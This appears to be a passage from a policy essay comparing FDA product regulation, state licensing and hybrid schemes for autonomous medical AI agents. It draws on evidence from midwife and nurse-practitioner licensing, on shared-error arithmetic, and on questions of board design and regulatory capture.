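Some critics would object to licensing the system that renewed the woman's metformin prescription even if the courts could always find somebody to compensate her for her injury, because they think software differs from a doctor in ways unrelated to blame. Joshua Sharfstein, the former FDA official, published six principles for overseeing AI agents in *JAMA Health Forum* on 24 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the first two are a response to the proposals to license agents like clinicians. An agent is "a technology product sold for profit", and it can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician can. Sharfstein therefore wants independent checks on what companies claim for their agents, and carefully chosen conditions of use.

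### A product with a sales department

Some doctors oversell their services, but a company has more to gain from exaggeration. A doctor can see perhaps 25 patients a day, while a company can add 100,000 users to an app at little extra cost. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes one common exaggeration, in which people call a system an independent agent although it works within tight constraints and depends on human oversight.

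Product law suits this problem because it starts from the seller's claims. The FDA assesses a device against its intended use and can act against a misleading label, while the Federal Trade Commission polices most device advertising. Medical boards investigate complaints about doctors and have little experience auditing a company's statistics. An independent checker would probably have asked Doctronic to test its system on prescription renewals instead of urgent-care visits.

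The FDA has less control over conditions of use. Sharfstein wants clinicians and their professional organisations to work with developers to define which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians, and how much access patients have to it. He gives the example of a counselling agent that may help in moderation but do harm at more than 12 hours a day. Nonalgorithmic comments that a clinician can tell helpful use from harmful use and the software cannot. This is only partly right, since software can count hours better than any clinician. But it is worse at judging why somebody is talking to it at 4 a.m., and a company that earns money from use has little reason to find out.

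Supporters of licensing can reply that Sharfstein's conditions of use amount to a scope of practice. The FDA cannot stop a doctor from using an authorised device in an unapproved way, whereas a licence could limit the patients, the setting and even the hours of use. So Sharfstein's point about claims favours a product regulator, but his point about conditions of use leaves a large role for a practice regulator.

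### Do medical boards have the expertise?

In November 2025, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the licensing proposal by Bressman and colleagues and an editorial responding to it in the same issue. In the editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the proposal a "clever thought experiment". They think existing rules can cover many single-purpose AI tools. Generative AI is harder to regulate because people use it in so many contexts and because its errors can resemble human ones, such as gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement.

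The editorial raises three difficulties. Somebody would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before release, which probably means some central regulation. Nobody has settled who would oversee the system's decisions and be liable for its errors. Medical boards are well placed to license people, but it "remains to be seen" whether a similar approach could develop the necessary expertise in AI.

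The doubt about expertise seems well founded. A board that investigates a doctor can ask another doctor to read the charts, but to investigate an update to a base model it would also need engineers and statisticians. If each of the 50 states hired five such people at $200,000 a year, they would spend $50 million a year in total and compete with technology companies for the same staff. A single national team could do most of the testing for much less.

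Supporters of licensing largely accept this. Bressman's and Bergman's teams both say their model would need new federal capabilities, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. But a federal body that employs engineers to test medical software before release would look much like the FDA. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens after the test. Although the editorial by Rittenberg and colleagues lists problems with licensing, it concludes that a licence would be more flexible than current regulation and would allow continuous evaluation.

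### Copies and shared errors

A state examines every doctor because graduates of the same school can differ greatly. Copies of the same software, with the same settings and data, differ only in the random variation of their answers, so a regulator can test one copy and learn about all of them, which is how product regulation normally works.

The test has to be broad, though, because a model's competence is uneven. McCoy, an expert whom Medscape (2026) interviewed, describes a "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another. A doctor who manages heart failure well can usually be trusted to convert milligrams to grams, but a regulator should test a model on both.

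Copying also changes how errors spread. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have 1,500 patients, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of adopting a harmful habit, such as raising a dose without checking kidney function. On average, ten doctors will adopt it, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 17. If the habit seriously injures one patient in 1,000 each year, ten doctors with 15,000 patients between them will cause about 15 serious injuries a year.

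Now suppose one AI system treats all 1.5 million patients and has the same 1% chance of the same fault. The expected number of injuries is still 15 a year, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,500.

| | 1,000 doctors | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected patients exposed | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance that nobody is exposed | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that everybody is exposed | Practically zero | 1% |
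| Injuries a year if the fault occurs | 1.5 for each affected doctor | 1,500 |

A health service has good reason to prefer the doctors, even though the average number of injuries is the same. It can cope with 15 injuries every year more easily than 1,500 in a single year, and patients would have nowhere else to go while the only AI system was out of use.

Detection makes the comparison less one-sided. A doctor whose habit injures three patients every two years may keep it for an entire career. The faulty system would injure about 29 people a week, or about 115 in total if the regulator stopped it after four weeks. Multiplied by the 1% chance of the fault, that is an average of 1.2 injuries, compared with 15 a year from the doctors. Shared errors can therefore be less harmful than scattered ones when monitoring is good, but they are worse if nobody is monitoring or if the harm takes years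 to appear, as with a missed cancer.

Monitoring is harder when software acts by itself. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres, warns that, compared with a clinician's misreading of an AI recommendation, failures of agentic AI happen faster, are harder to trace and are more likely to cause further harm before anyone notices.

Doctors' errors aren't fully independent either, because doctors read the same guidelines and hear from the same drug companies. In the 1980s many American doctors gave flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, to prevent sudden death. A large trial found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Thousands of separately licensed doctors had made the same mistake, and it took a trial of the drugs to expose it. Licensing checks individuals,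 so it offers little protection against an error that a whole profession shares.

### Testing once, releasing slowly

Every copy of an AI system shares the same faults, which justifies spending far more on testing one system than any state would spend on examining one doctor. A $15 million trial of a system that serves 1.5 million patients costs $10 per patient. If 1% of systems have a fault and the trial catches nine out of ten of those, only about 0.1% of the systems that pass will have it.

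The regulator can also limit how many people are exposed to an undetected fault. Suppose a system starts with 1,500 patients, and the number of patients increases tenfold each month as long as none has been seriously harmed. The table shows what would happen at each stage with a severe fault, which injures one patient in 1,000 a month, and with a rare one, which injures one in 100,000.

| Patients | Severe fault: expected injuries | Chance of at least one | Rare fault: expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
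|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 78% | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 15,000 | 15 | Over 99.9% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 150,000 | 150 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500 | Over 99.9% | 15 | Over 99.9% |

A severe fault would almost certainly be detected by the second stage, after about five injuries on average instead of 1,500. The benefit is smaller for the rare fault, with about four injuries instead of 15, because the early stages are too small to reveal it. The figures assume that somebody connects each injury with the software and that the first patients resemble the later ones. A company that starts with healthy 40-year-olds will learn little about how safe the software is for frail 85-year-olds.

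Staged release fits either kind of regulation. A product regulator could set limits for each stage in its authorisation, and a licensing board could raise a cap on patient numbers at each stage. Every major update would need its own staged release, since any update can introduce a new fault.

A state could also require two suppliers. If two systems each treat half the patients and their faults are independent, the chance that every patient is exposed to a fault falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, although the chance that some patients are exposed rises to about 1 in 50. The second system could also take some patients if the state had to suspend the first. But two products from different companies may run on the same base model and share its weaknesses, so the state would need to know what each product is built on.

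### The FDA borrows from medical training

The most developed alternative to a licence is a reformed FDA route. The FDA already has national authority over devices, and its discussion paper of August 2026 copies much from the licensing proposals. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA paper cites the *JAMA* article by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

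The FDA would first place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information to directing the user, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high risk. A system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as mere information.

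The equivalent of the examination is a set of benchmarks covering ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, gathering information, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. The FDA would count refusing too much or sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure. Another AI model could grade the answers, provided it was independent of both the device company and the developer of the base model. A grader built on the same model might share the errors it was supposed to find.

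The next step, clinical confirmation, has five possible forms:

- testing the system on past patients' data
- running it on current patients with its output hidden
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- carrying out a prospective study

The standard could be a clinical panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance. The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device, so the evidence might still be insufficient for a system that treats patients by itself.

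In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers most of this to be ordinary verification and validation under new names. Lenz also points out that the FDA has not explained how a company should define acceptable performance for software whose outputs vary, a question that arguably comes before the choice of tests.

The boldest idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has any sales. Gottlieb proposed something similar in 2025 for software that informs clinicians. He would exempt it from review before release if it met the FDA's design criteria, then check it against its results in practice.

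The numbers on shared errors suggest that this exchange is safer when a system has few patients and someone is watching closely. With 1,500 patients, the regulator can tolerate a good deal of doubt. If the system launches to 1.5 million people, monitoring may find the fault only after hundreds of injuries. The monitoring may also be unreliable. An attorney told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies' own updates, and the ethicist Kellie Owens said that vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

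The FDA received more than 500 comments offering conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The AMA called in October for oversight in proportion to risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers are not necessarily the most impartial evaluators, however, so there would still need to be an outside check on how they carry out that responsibility.

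Commenters also disagree about which software the FDA should cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the grid but wants software outside the legal definition of a device kept out of it. The policy director of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA has left the question open. Covington notes that the agency's paper doesn't specify which functions are devices or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

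Supporters of licensing can fairly treat the paper as a partial victory, because an FDA that adopted examinations, supervised trials and repeated checks would have accepted much of their argument. They can also reply that an FDA authorisation normally has no end date and doesn't settle who may practise medicine. Lenz thinks the agency might also need new powers for the monitoring. In that case, either approach would require Congress to act, although amending the device law is probably easier than creating a new agency.

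### Europe certifies the product and regulates its users

The European Union regulates clinical software as a product. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The blood-pressure system would probably be in class IIb or III. A notified body, usually a private organisation that a national government has designated, reviews the evidence and audits the company at least once a year.

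The certificate lasts at most five years before it needs renewal, so approval under product regulation can expire. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the fixed limit with periodic reviews.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's approval. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The hospital, which the act calls a deployer, must assign competent staff to oversee the system, follow the instructions for use and keep the logs. These duties are conditions of use within a product law, though they do not require a clinician to review every case.

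The act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed applying most of the duties to medical devices only through later rules under the device law. Since August 2025 the act has also required companies that make base models to tell firms building on them what the models can and cannot do, whereas the FDA is considering a voluntary file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

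A supporter of licensing would point out that the European certificate does not settle who may use a device. The device regulation expressly lets each country restrict a device to certain professionals or institutions, or require a prescription for it. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate for a system that prescribes by itself and still be unable to use it in a country where only doctors may prescribe. Europe, like the United States, regulates products separately from practice, so a national government that wanted to allow autonomous prescribing would still have to write something like a licence.

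### Britain's test programme

In 2024 the United Kingdom's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), started a test programme called the AI Airlock. In it, companies, regulators and the health service work through problems that the existing rules handle badly. The first group of products included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines, software that drafts part of a radiology report, and a service that monitors other AI tools in hospitals. The programme aims to work out what evidence the regulator should ask for. Unlike Utah's sandbox, it does not permit companies to treat patients.

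In September 2025, the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and professor of regulatory science. The commission collected evidence from December 2025 to February 2026 and was to recommend a new framework during 2026.

British practice already combines product certification with other kinds of permission. DERM, which assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions, obtained a European class III certificate in 2025 that allows it to make some decisions without a dermatologist. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to use, then recommended it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin.

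Some developers want less repetition in how tools are assessed. Zaid Al-Fagih, a former National Health Service doctor who runs the company Rhazes AI, calls the British approval process slow, expensive and opaque. In *AI won't wait for regulators*, he proposes one national assurance process that every hospital would recognise, plus a public benchmark showing how tools perform on real clinical tasks. Hospitals would then decide which tools to use and where. He has a commercial interest, but he is right that strict rules can push doctors towards general chatbots that nobody has assessed for medicine.

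His plan closely resembles a licence followed by hospital privileges. Bergman and colleagues could accept nearly all of it, but would probably object to how much it relies on doctors to check the AI's output. Trials of clinicians working with AI support that objection.

### Dividing the work between two regulators

In a hybrid system, a product regulator tests the software and a practice regulator decides who may use it and how. Several licensing proposals take this approach. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA set the level of physician oversight and state boards enforce it. The fallback plan of Bressman and colleagues divides the work between the same bodies. California's vetoed SB 903 would have let FDA-authorised software talk to patients while a licensed professional made the therapeutic decisions.

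Since the 1990s, the United States has regulated both the machines used for breast screening and the clinics and doctors who use them. The FDA authorises mammography machines as devices, but under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 a clinic also needs a certificate to use one. The certificate lasts up to three years, and inspectors visit every year. Doctors must read 240 examinations under supervision before they qualify to read the images, and then at least 960 every two years. If a clinic's images are poor, the FDA can suspend its certificate without taking the machine off the market, and can make the clinic notify patients at risk.

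The blood-pressure system could follow the same pattern. The FDA would test the dosing rules and the conversation once for the whole country, set the highest level of independence the evidence supports, and cap the number of patients at each stage. A state would then certify the clinic. State inspectors would check that laboratory results reach the software in the right units and that named clinicians take the handovers and have time for them. Inspectors could learn to do this without knowing how to evaluate a language model, which largely answers the editorial's doubt about expertise.

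The two regulators would still need to share information. If Ohio found that the system was missing kidney problems, it would have to tell the FDA quickly, because the same version would be running everywhere. The state would also need the FDA's test results, parts of which the company may regard as trade secrets.

Federal and state regulators might disagree. Suppose the FDA authorises the system to act alone, but Ohio requires a clinician to approve every dose. The company could argue that federal law overrides Ohio's rule, because the device statute bars states from adding safety requirements for a device that differ from the federal ones. Ohio would answer that it was regulating medical practice. Courts have usually given states more room when the FDA has set no specific requirements for a device, so more detailed federal testing requirements could weaken the states' position. Congress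 could avoid years of litigation by stating which conditions the states may add.

An inspector can visit a mammography clinic, but a phone app may have no clinic to visit. England partly addresses this through its Care Quality Commission, which registers organisations that provide care, including online ones, separately from the MHRA's regulation of devices. In 2024 the Commission approved Flok Health, a company whose AI system conducts video physiotherapy appointments for back pain. A state could similarly treat the company behind an app as the clinic, and require it to have a laboratory connection, clinicians on call and a limit on patient numbers before the app treats anyone in that state.

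## Has licensing protected patients, and whom else does it serve?

A state that certifies the company behind an app relies on the old assumption that patients are safer when the government decides who may treat them. That assumption is hard to test for doctors because most American states were already licensing them by 1900, when national death statistics began. Better evidence comes from midwives and nurse practitioners.

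### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home, with one doctor or midwife responsible for the delivery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used death records from 1900 to 1940 to study the effect of state laws requiring midwives to hold a licence. They compared the change in maternal deaths after a state passed such a law with the change over the same years in states without one.

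Midwife licensing laws cut maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 47 for every 100,000 births at the average rate of the time. Assuming midwives attended 40% of births, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%. General improvements in hygiene probably don't explain the drop, because deaths from sepsis and tetanus outside childbirth did not show the same pattern. The effect was larger in states that required a diploma from a midwifery school, and in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly.

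The doctors who campaigned for these laws had mixed motives. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of all deaths in childbirth, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. A licence can evidently save lives even if some of its supporters want to get rid of competitors.

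The study measures the effect of a first licence in a market that had none. Tightening existing rules seems to do much less. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle on Air Force recruits. Recruits who grew up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although there was evidence that strict rules raised the price of basic dental work.

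Health chatbots are more like the midwives of 1900 than like those dentists, because hardly anybody checks the chatbots before patients use them. Some midwife licences required little. Mississippi, for example, set no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. An AI licence that mainly tested whether a system refers patients to a doctor in time might therefore do some good. But midwives could learn to prevent infection, and nobody knows whether chatbots have a fault as deadly and as easy to correct.

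### Nurse practitioners without a supervisor

Research on nurse practitioners examines a later step, when a state stops requiring physicians to supervise nurse practitioners who are already licensed. The results are mostly reassuring. Markowitz and Smith (2023), in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, used the National Practitioner Data Bank to compare states before and after they dropped the requirement. Malpractice payouts against nurse practitioners did not rise, nor did official actions against them for unsafe practice or prescribing violations. Payouts against physicians fell by 21–24%, perhaps partly because patients could no longer sue a supervising physician over a nurse's mistake.

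Malpractice payouts are a crude measure, since few injured patients file claims. Other studies measure how patients use care. *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) found that independence led to more routine checkups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can manage. McMichael (2026) found fewer hospital admissions for such conditions in discharge records from 2010 to 2019, with the largest reductions in diabetes and high blood pressure.

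Ahn (2026) found in *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* that the sickest patients increased their visits to independent nurse practitioners by 46% over four years, while healthier people's visits hardly changed. Diagnoses of chronic disease rose, but patients' health scores did not improve. More diagnosis may take years to make people healthier, or may not do so at all.

These findings support letting a proven practitioner work alone, but they offer little evidence on how to prove a new kind of practitioner. The nurses already had their degrees and experience when the law changed. The supervision they lost may also have been slight, since a supervising physician need not have met the patient. An AI system that has only passed an examination lacks the experience these nurses had before they worked unsupervised.

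### What happens when a nurse replaces a doctor?

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) measured what happens to patients who see a nurse practitioner instead of a physician, which changes in state law can't reveal. It analysed 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which let nurse practitioners work unsupervised from December 2016.

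The departments assigned healthier patients to nurse practitioners than to physicians, so a direct comparison of outcomes favours the nurse practitioners. Their patients stayed for 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for physicians' patients, and fewer of them had a preventable hospital admission within 30 days (0.8% against 1.4%). To account for the difference in patients' health, Chan and Chen used the staff rota, which managers set months ahead. A patient who arrives on a day with more nurse practitioners on duty is more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

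That comparison reversed the result. Nurse practitioners lengthened stays by 11%, raised the cost of emergency care by 7% and increased preventable admissions by 20%. Such admissions are rare, so the 20% increase means roughly one extra admission for every 400 patients. The study found no clear difference in deaths. The differences in length of stay and cost were smaller for simpler cases.

Productivity varied more within each profession than between the two. When a nurse practitioner and a physician were paired at random, the nurse practitioner was more productive in up to 38% of pairs. A physician's licence is therefore a fairly rough guide to how well its holder will perform.

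Both professions have used the study selectively. Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an article for the AMA, presents it as clear proof that nurse practitioners provide lower-quality emergency care. In the same article, Chan warns that the study does not show that every physician outperforms every nurse practitioner, and that its findings may not apply to primary care. The Emergency Nurses Association criticised the study's methods, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The study cannot isolate the effect of the licence, because the two groups also differ in selection, training and experience.

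The reversal is the most useful part for AI, because a system that treats the easy cases and hands the rest to clinicians will nearly always look better than those clinicians. If a company can earn a full licence by matching human results, as under the Cicero act, the state must first make sure that the system's patients and the clinicians' patients are alike.

### Fewer competitors and higher prices

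Economists have long suspected that licensing mainly benefits the people who hold the licences. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that the American Medical Association used its influence over the approval of medical schools to keep the number of doctors down. He thought this had reduced both the quantity and quality of medical care. Friedman preferred certification, under which the government vouches for qualified people but lets patients choose someone without a certificate.

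Later research supports the claim about money better than the claim about quality. About a third of American jobs now involve a licence, and Anderson and colleagues cite estimates that licensed workers earn 11–18% more than comparable workers without one. Higher pay could reflect better work, but Chan and Chen note that there is little evidence from modern workplaces to show whether it does. In medicine, one study linked more expensive checkups for children to limits on what nurse practitioners may prescribe, but found no difference in infant deaths.

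The evidence on midwives is a serious problem for Friedman's view. Mothers could already choose a trained midwife before the laws, yet many more of them died then than afterwards. Certification also works badly if the people who choose the cheapest practitioner are those least able to recognise a bad one.

A licence usually closes an open market, and a licence for health chatbots would do that. But the law already reserves prescribing for people, so a licence for AI prescribing would admit a new competitor. Someone who shares Friedman's distrust of licensing could reasonably oppose the chatbot licence and support the prescribing one.

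### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court dealt with a professional board that had tried to keep out competitors. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, although state law did not say whether whitening was dentistry. The letters led non-dentists to stop offering the service.

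The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that the law does not apply to a state's own decisions. The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must have no stake in the market, must examine the substance of the board's decision, and must have the power to reject or change it. The dissenters objected that states had put professionals on such boards for more than a century, and that the majority had not said how many members amount to control.

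A dispute over telemedicine soon tested the ruling. The Texas Medical Board had adopted a rule that generally required a doctor to see a new patient in person before prescribing. Teladoc, a company that offers consultations by telephone, sued, and in 2015 a federal judge blocked the rule while the case went on. Texas changed its law in 2017, and Teladoc dropped the suit.

A medical board that ordered an AI company to stop treating patients would face the same risk, unless a neutral state official had reviewed the order. The ruling does not stop doctors from giving advice, so Utah's medical board could safely urge the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. It also does not stop a legislature from banning AI prescribing, even if doctors lobbied for the ban.

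### What physicians stand to gain

Physicians have had similar disputes before, over what nurse practitioners may do. In 2021 alone, legislators in 22 states introduced 42 bills on the subject, and six became law, according to Markowitz and Smith. The AMA told Kansas that letting advanced nurses practise without physicians would threaten patients' health and safety, and it makes much the same argument about AI.

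Its policy also says that clinical decisions influenced by AI should involve a "qualified human", and defines this as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. The text appears in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), the proposed resolution against independent licences for AI. A nurse practitioner who has treated high blood pressure for 20 years would not qualify, even in a state that lets her treat it alone. Excluding her is hard to justify on safety grounds. The physician requirement would also make checking the AI's work more expensive, since nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, and would rule out clinics that have a nurse but no doctor.

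Physicians can have a stake in a decision and still be right about it. The Utah board's members had a stake in prescribing, but the state accepted several of their objections to the drug list. A good process would hear physicians' evidence without giving them the final decision.

### What AI companies stand to gain

The companies want a licence that is quick to get, valid everywhere and hard to restrict. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a memo about the first version of its act, promises investors legal certainty and says start-ups could deploy highly autonomous systems without waiting years for federal clearance. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, also runs a venture capital firm that invests in health technology.

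Under the act, a new restriction needs the votes of two-thirds of the advisory board, or six of its nine members. The Cicero Institute says this requirement prevents capture by professionals who want to protect their field from competition. The board has four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four members with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or ethics. Even if all the clinicians and the public member support a restriction, they need one more vote. Any four members can block it, and an absent member in effect votes against it.

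Relaxing a rule requires no such vote. The official who runs the system could act alone to repeal a limit on doses, but would need six votes to restore it after patients were harmed. The act also presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk and supports the claim with data, much of which will belong to the companies. The governor may dismiss any board member at any time without giving a reason. A governor who has promoted the state as a home for AI companies could therefore remove a member who votes to restrict them.

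The limits on other boards have a better justification. Without them, a medical board could defeat the licence indirectly by disciplining every doctor who worked with a licensed company. But the act also prevents those boards from requiring doctors to supervise a licensed company's system, even when there is good evidence that it needs supervision. A state could instead let a board propose a restriction and have a neutral official approve or reject it within 60 days. That would follow the Supreme Court's reasoning in the dental case and protect companies from a hostile board while still giving the board a say. Nonalgorithmic notes that the act warns against serving the economic interests of health professions, while its own voting rule, damages cap and insurance provisions serve those of AI companies.

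GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that other developers are lobbying federal officials for one national licence, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on the development of AI models, though it might leave state rules on clinical use in place.

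A national licence would avoid duplicate testing, but lobbyists would have only one licensing body to influence, and any lenient decision would apply nationwide. The licence's effects could also be harder to study. The studies of midwives and nurse practitioners were possible only because states changed their laws at different times. If Congress licensed AI systems in every state on the same day, researchers would have no states without the licence to use as a comparison. Congress could avoid this problem by introducing the licence region by region, in random order.

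Large companies may even welcome strict rules, because they can spread the cost over more patients. A $15 million trial costs $10 per patient for a company with 1.5 million patients, but $1,000 per patient for a company with 15,000. The trial may still be worth having, and the state could make it more affordable for small companies by running shared trials and letting them start with less evidence and a low cap on patient numbers.

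The opposite approach is to require as little as possible. Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI* argues that the government should not require a clinician if a system is at least as accurate as the average clinician, adds no risk and explains itself clearly to patients. It predicts that prices will fall as products compete nationally, which is easier when states don't license devices. But competition can lower prices only if patients can compare quality, which they currently can't do.

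### The cost of waiting

Every month of testing also delays a system that could help people who struggle to see a doctor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the average wait for primary care at nearly three weeks, and some people have no doctor at all.

Suppose a new system could treat 50,000 people with untreated high blood pressure. If 1% of them have a stroke each year and treatment would prevent a quarter of those strokes, a year's delay allows 125 avoidable strokes. A good system might seriously injure 50 of these patients each year (one in 1,000), and a bad one 500 (one in 100).

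If a stroke and a serious injury count equally, releasing the good system for a year spares 75 people on balance, while releasing the bad one harms 375. A regulator that doesn't know which system it has can expect immediate release to do more good than harm only if the chance of a bad system is below one in six. Few regulators could be that confident about a new kind of product with little evidence behind it.

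But the state could start with 5,000 patients. In three months a bad system would injure about 12 of them and a good one about one, so the regulator could probably tell whether the system was bad. Meanwhile, the other 45,000 people would have about 28 strokes that treatment could have prevented. That loss is real, but much smaller than the loss from a year's delay.

If more people want to join than the cap allows, the state could choose participants by lottery. Those still waiting would then form a fair comparison group, and comparing strokes in the two groups would show the harm caused by delay. The Cicero act's right to expanded access would weaken this design, because a physician's referral would let many of the waiting patients bypass the cap.

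Another option for a state worried about access is to start by dropping any requirement that physicians supervise nurse practitioners. Xue, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of state nurse practitioner scope-of-practice regulation on health care delivery*, reviewed earlier studies and found that states with looser rules tended to have more nurse practitioners and more care, especially in rural areas. The evidence that nurse practitioners are safe is much stronger than the evidence for any autonomous AI system that prescribes.

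### Who should sit on an AI board?

Each of the main designs is vulnerable to somebody's interests.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State medical board | Mostly physicians | Mostly physicians, through licence fees | Members may lose work to the systems they judge |
| Cicero act | One state official, with an advisory board | AI companies, through fees | Easier to relax a rule than to tighten one |
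| Bergman's federal office | Federal officials, using benchmarks that medical bodies help to set | Developers, through fees | Companies supply the money and physicians shape the tests |
| Board with a public majority | Members with no stake in either side | Fees and a guaranteed public budget | Members depend on their staff for expertise |

The last design is probably the best, if the state pays for good staff. Britain has moved partway toward it in regulating doctors. Since 2009 the General Medical Council, which licenses them, has had equal numbers of doctors and lay members, and doctors no longer elect any of its members. An AI board could go further and use clinicians and engineers only as advisers, who would give their opinions in public but not make the decisions. The FDA's advisory committees work much like this.

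A conflict rule should keep people off the board if they hold shares in AI companies or take money from them, and should stop members from joining those companies for two years after they leave the board. The Cicero act has no such rule for its board, so it relies on the state's general ethics laws. Clinicians' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because almost any clinician could one day compete with an AI system. A retired physician has less to lose than one who still runs a practice, and a surgeon is unlikely to lose work to software that adjusts blood pressure drugs.

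Fees create a less obvious conflict. Suppose the board costs $2 million a year and licenses ten companies, one of which has 80% of the patients. A flat fee would be $200,000 each, which could drive out the smallest company. A fee per patient would be fairer, but the largest company would pay $1.6 million, and revoking its licence would cost the board most of its income. The legislature could solve this by guaranteeing the board's budget and keeping a year's worth in reserve. The Cicero act ends public funding once fees cover the board's costs.

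The board should need the same majority to loosen a rule as to tighten it. It also needs a deadline for deciding on applications, since any group that wants to keep AI out can do so by delay. If the board misses the deadline, the company could begin a small trial in which clinicians review every decision, rather than automatically receiving a provisional licence. This would let the company start without making patients rely only on its assurances.

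The board could guard against favouring doctors or companies by publishing the test results, the data on harm and its reasons for every approval and refusal, while keeping the software confidential. A company could then show if the board had protected doctors by rejecting a system that matched good clinicians on similar patients, and doctors could show if it had approved a system that had missed one emergency in ten.
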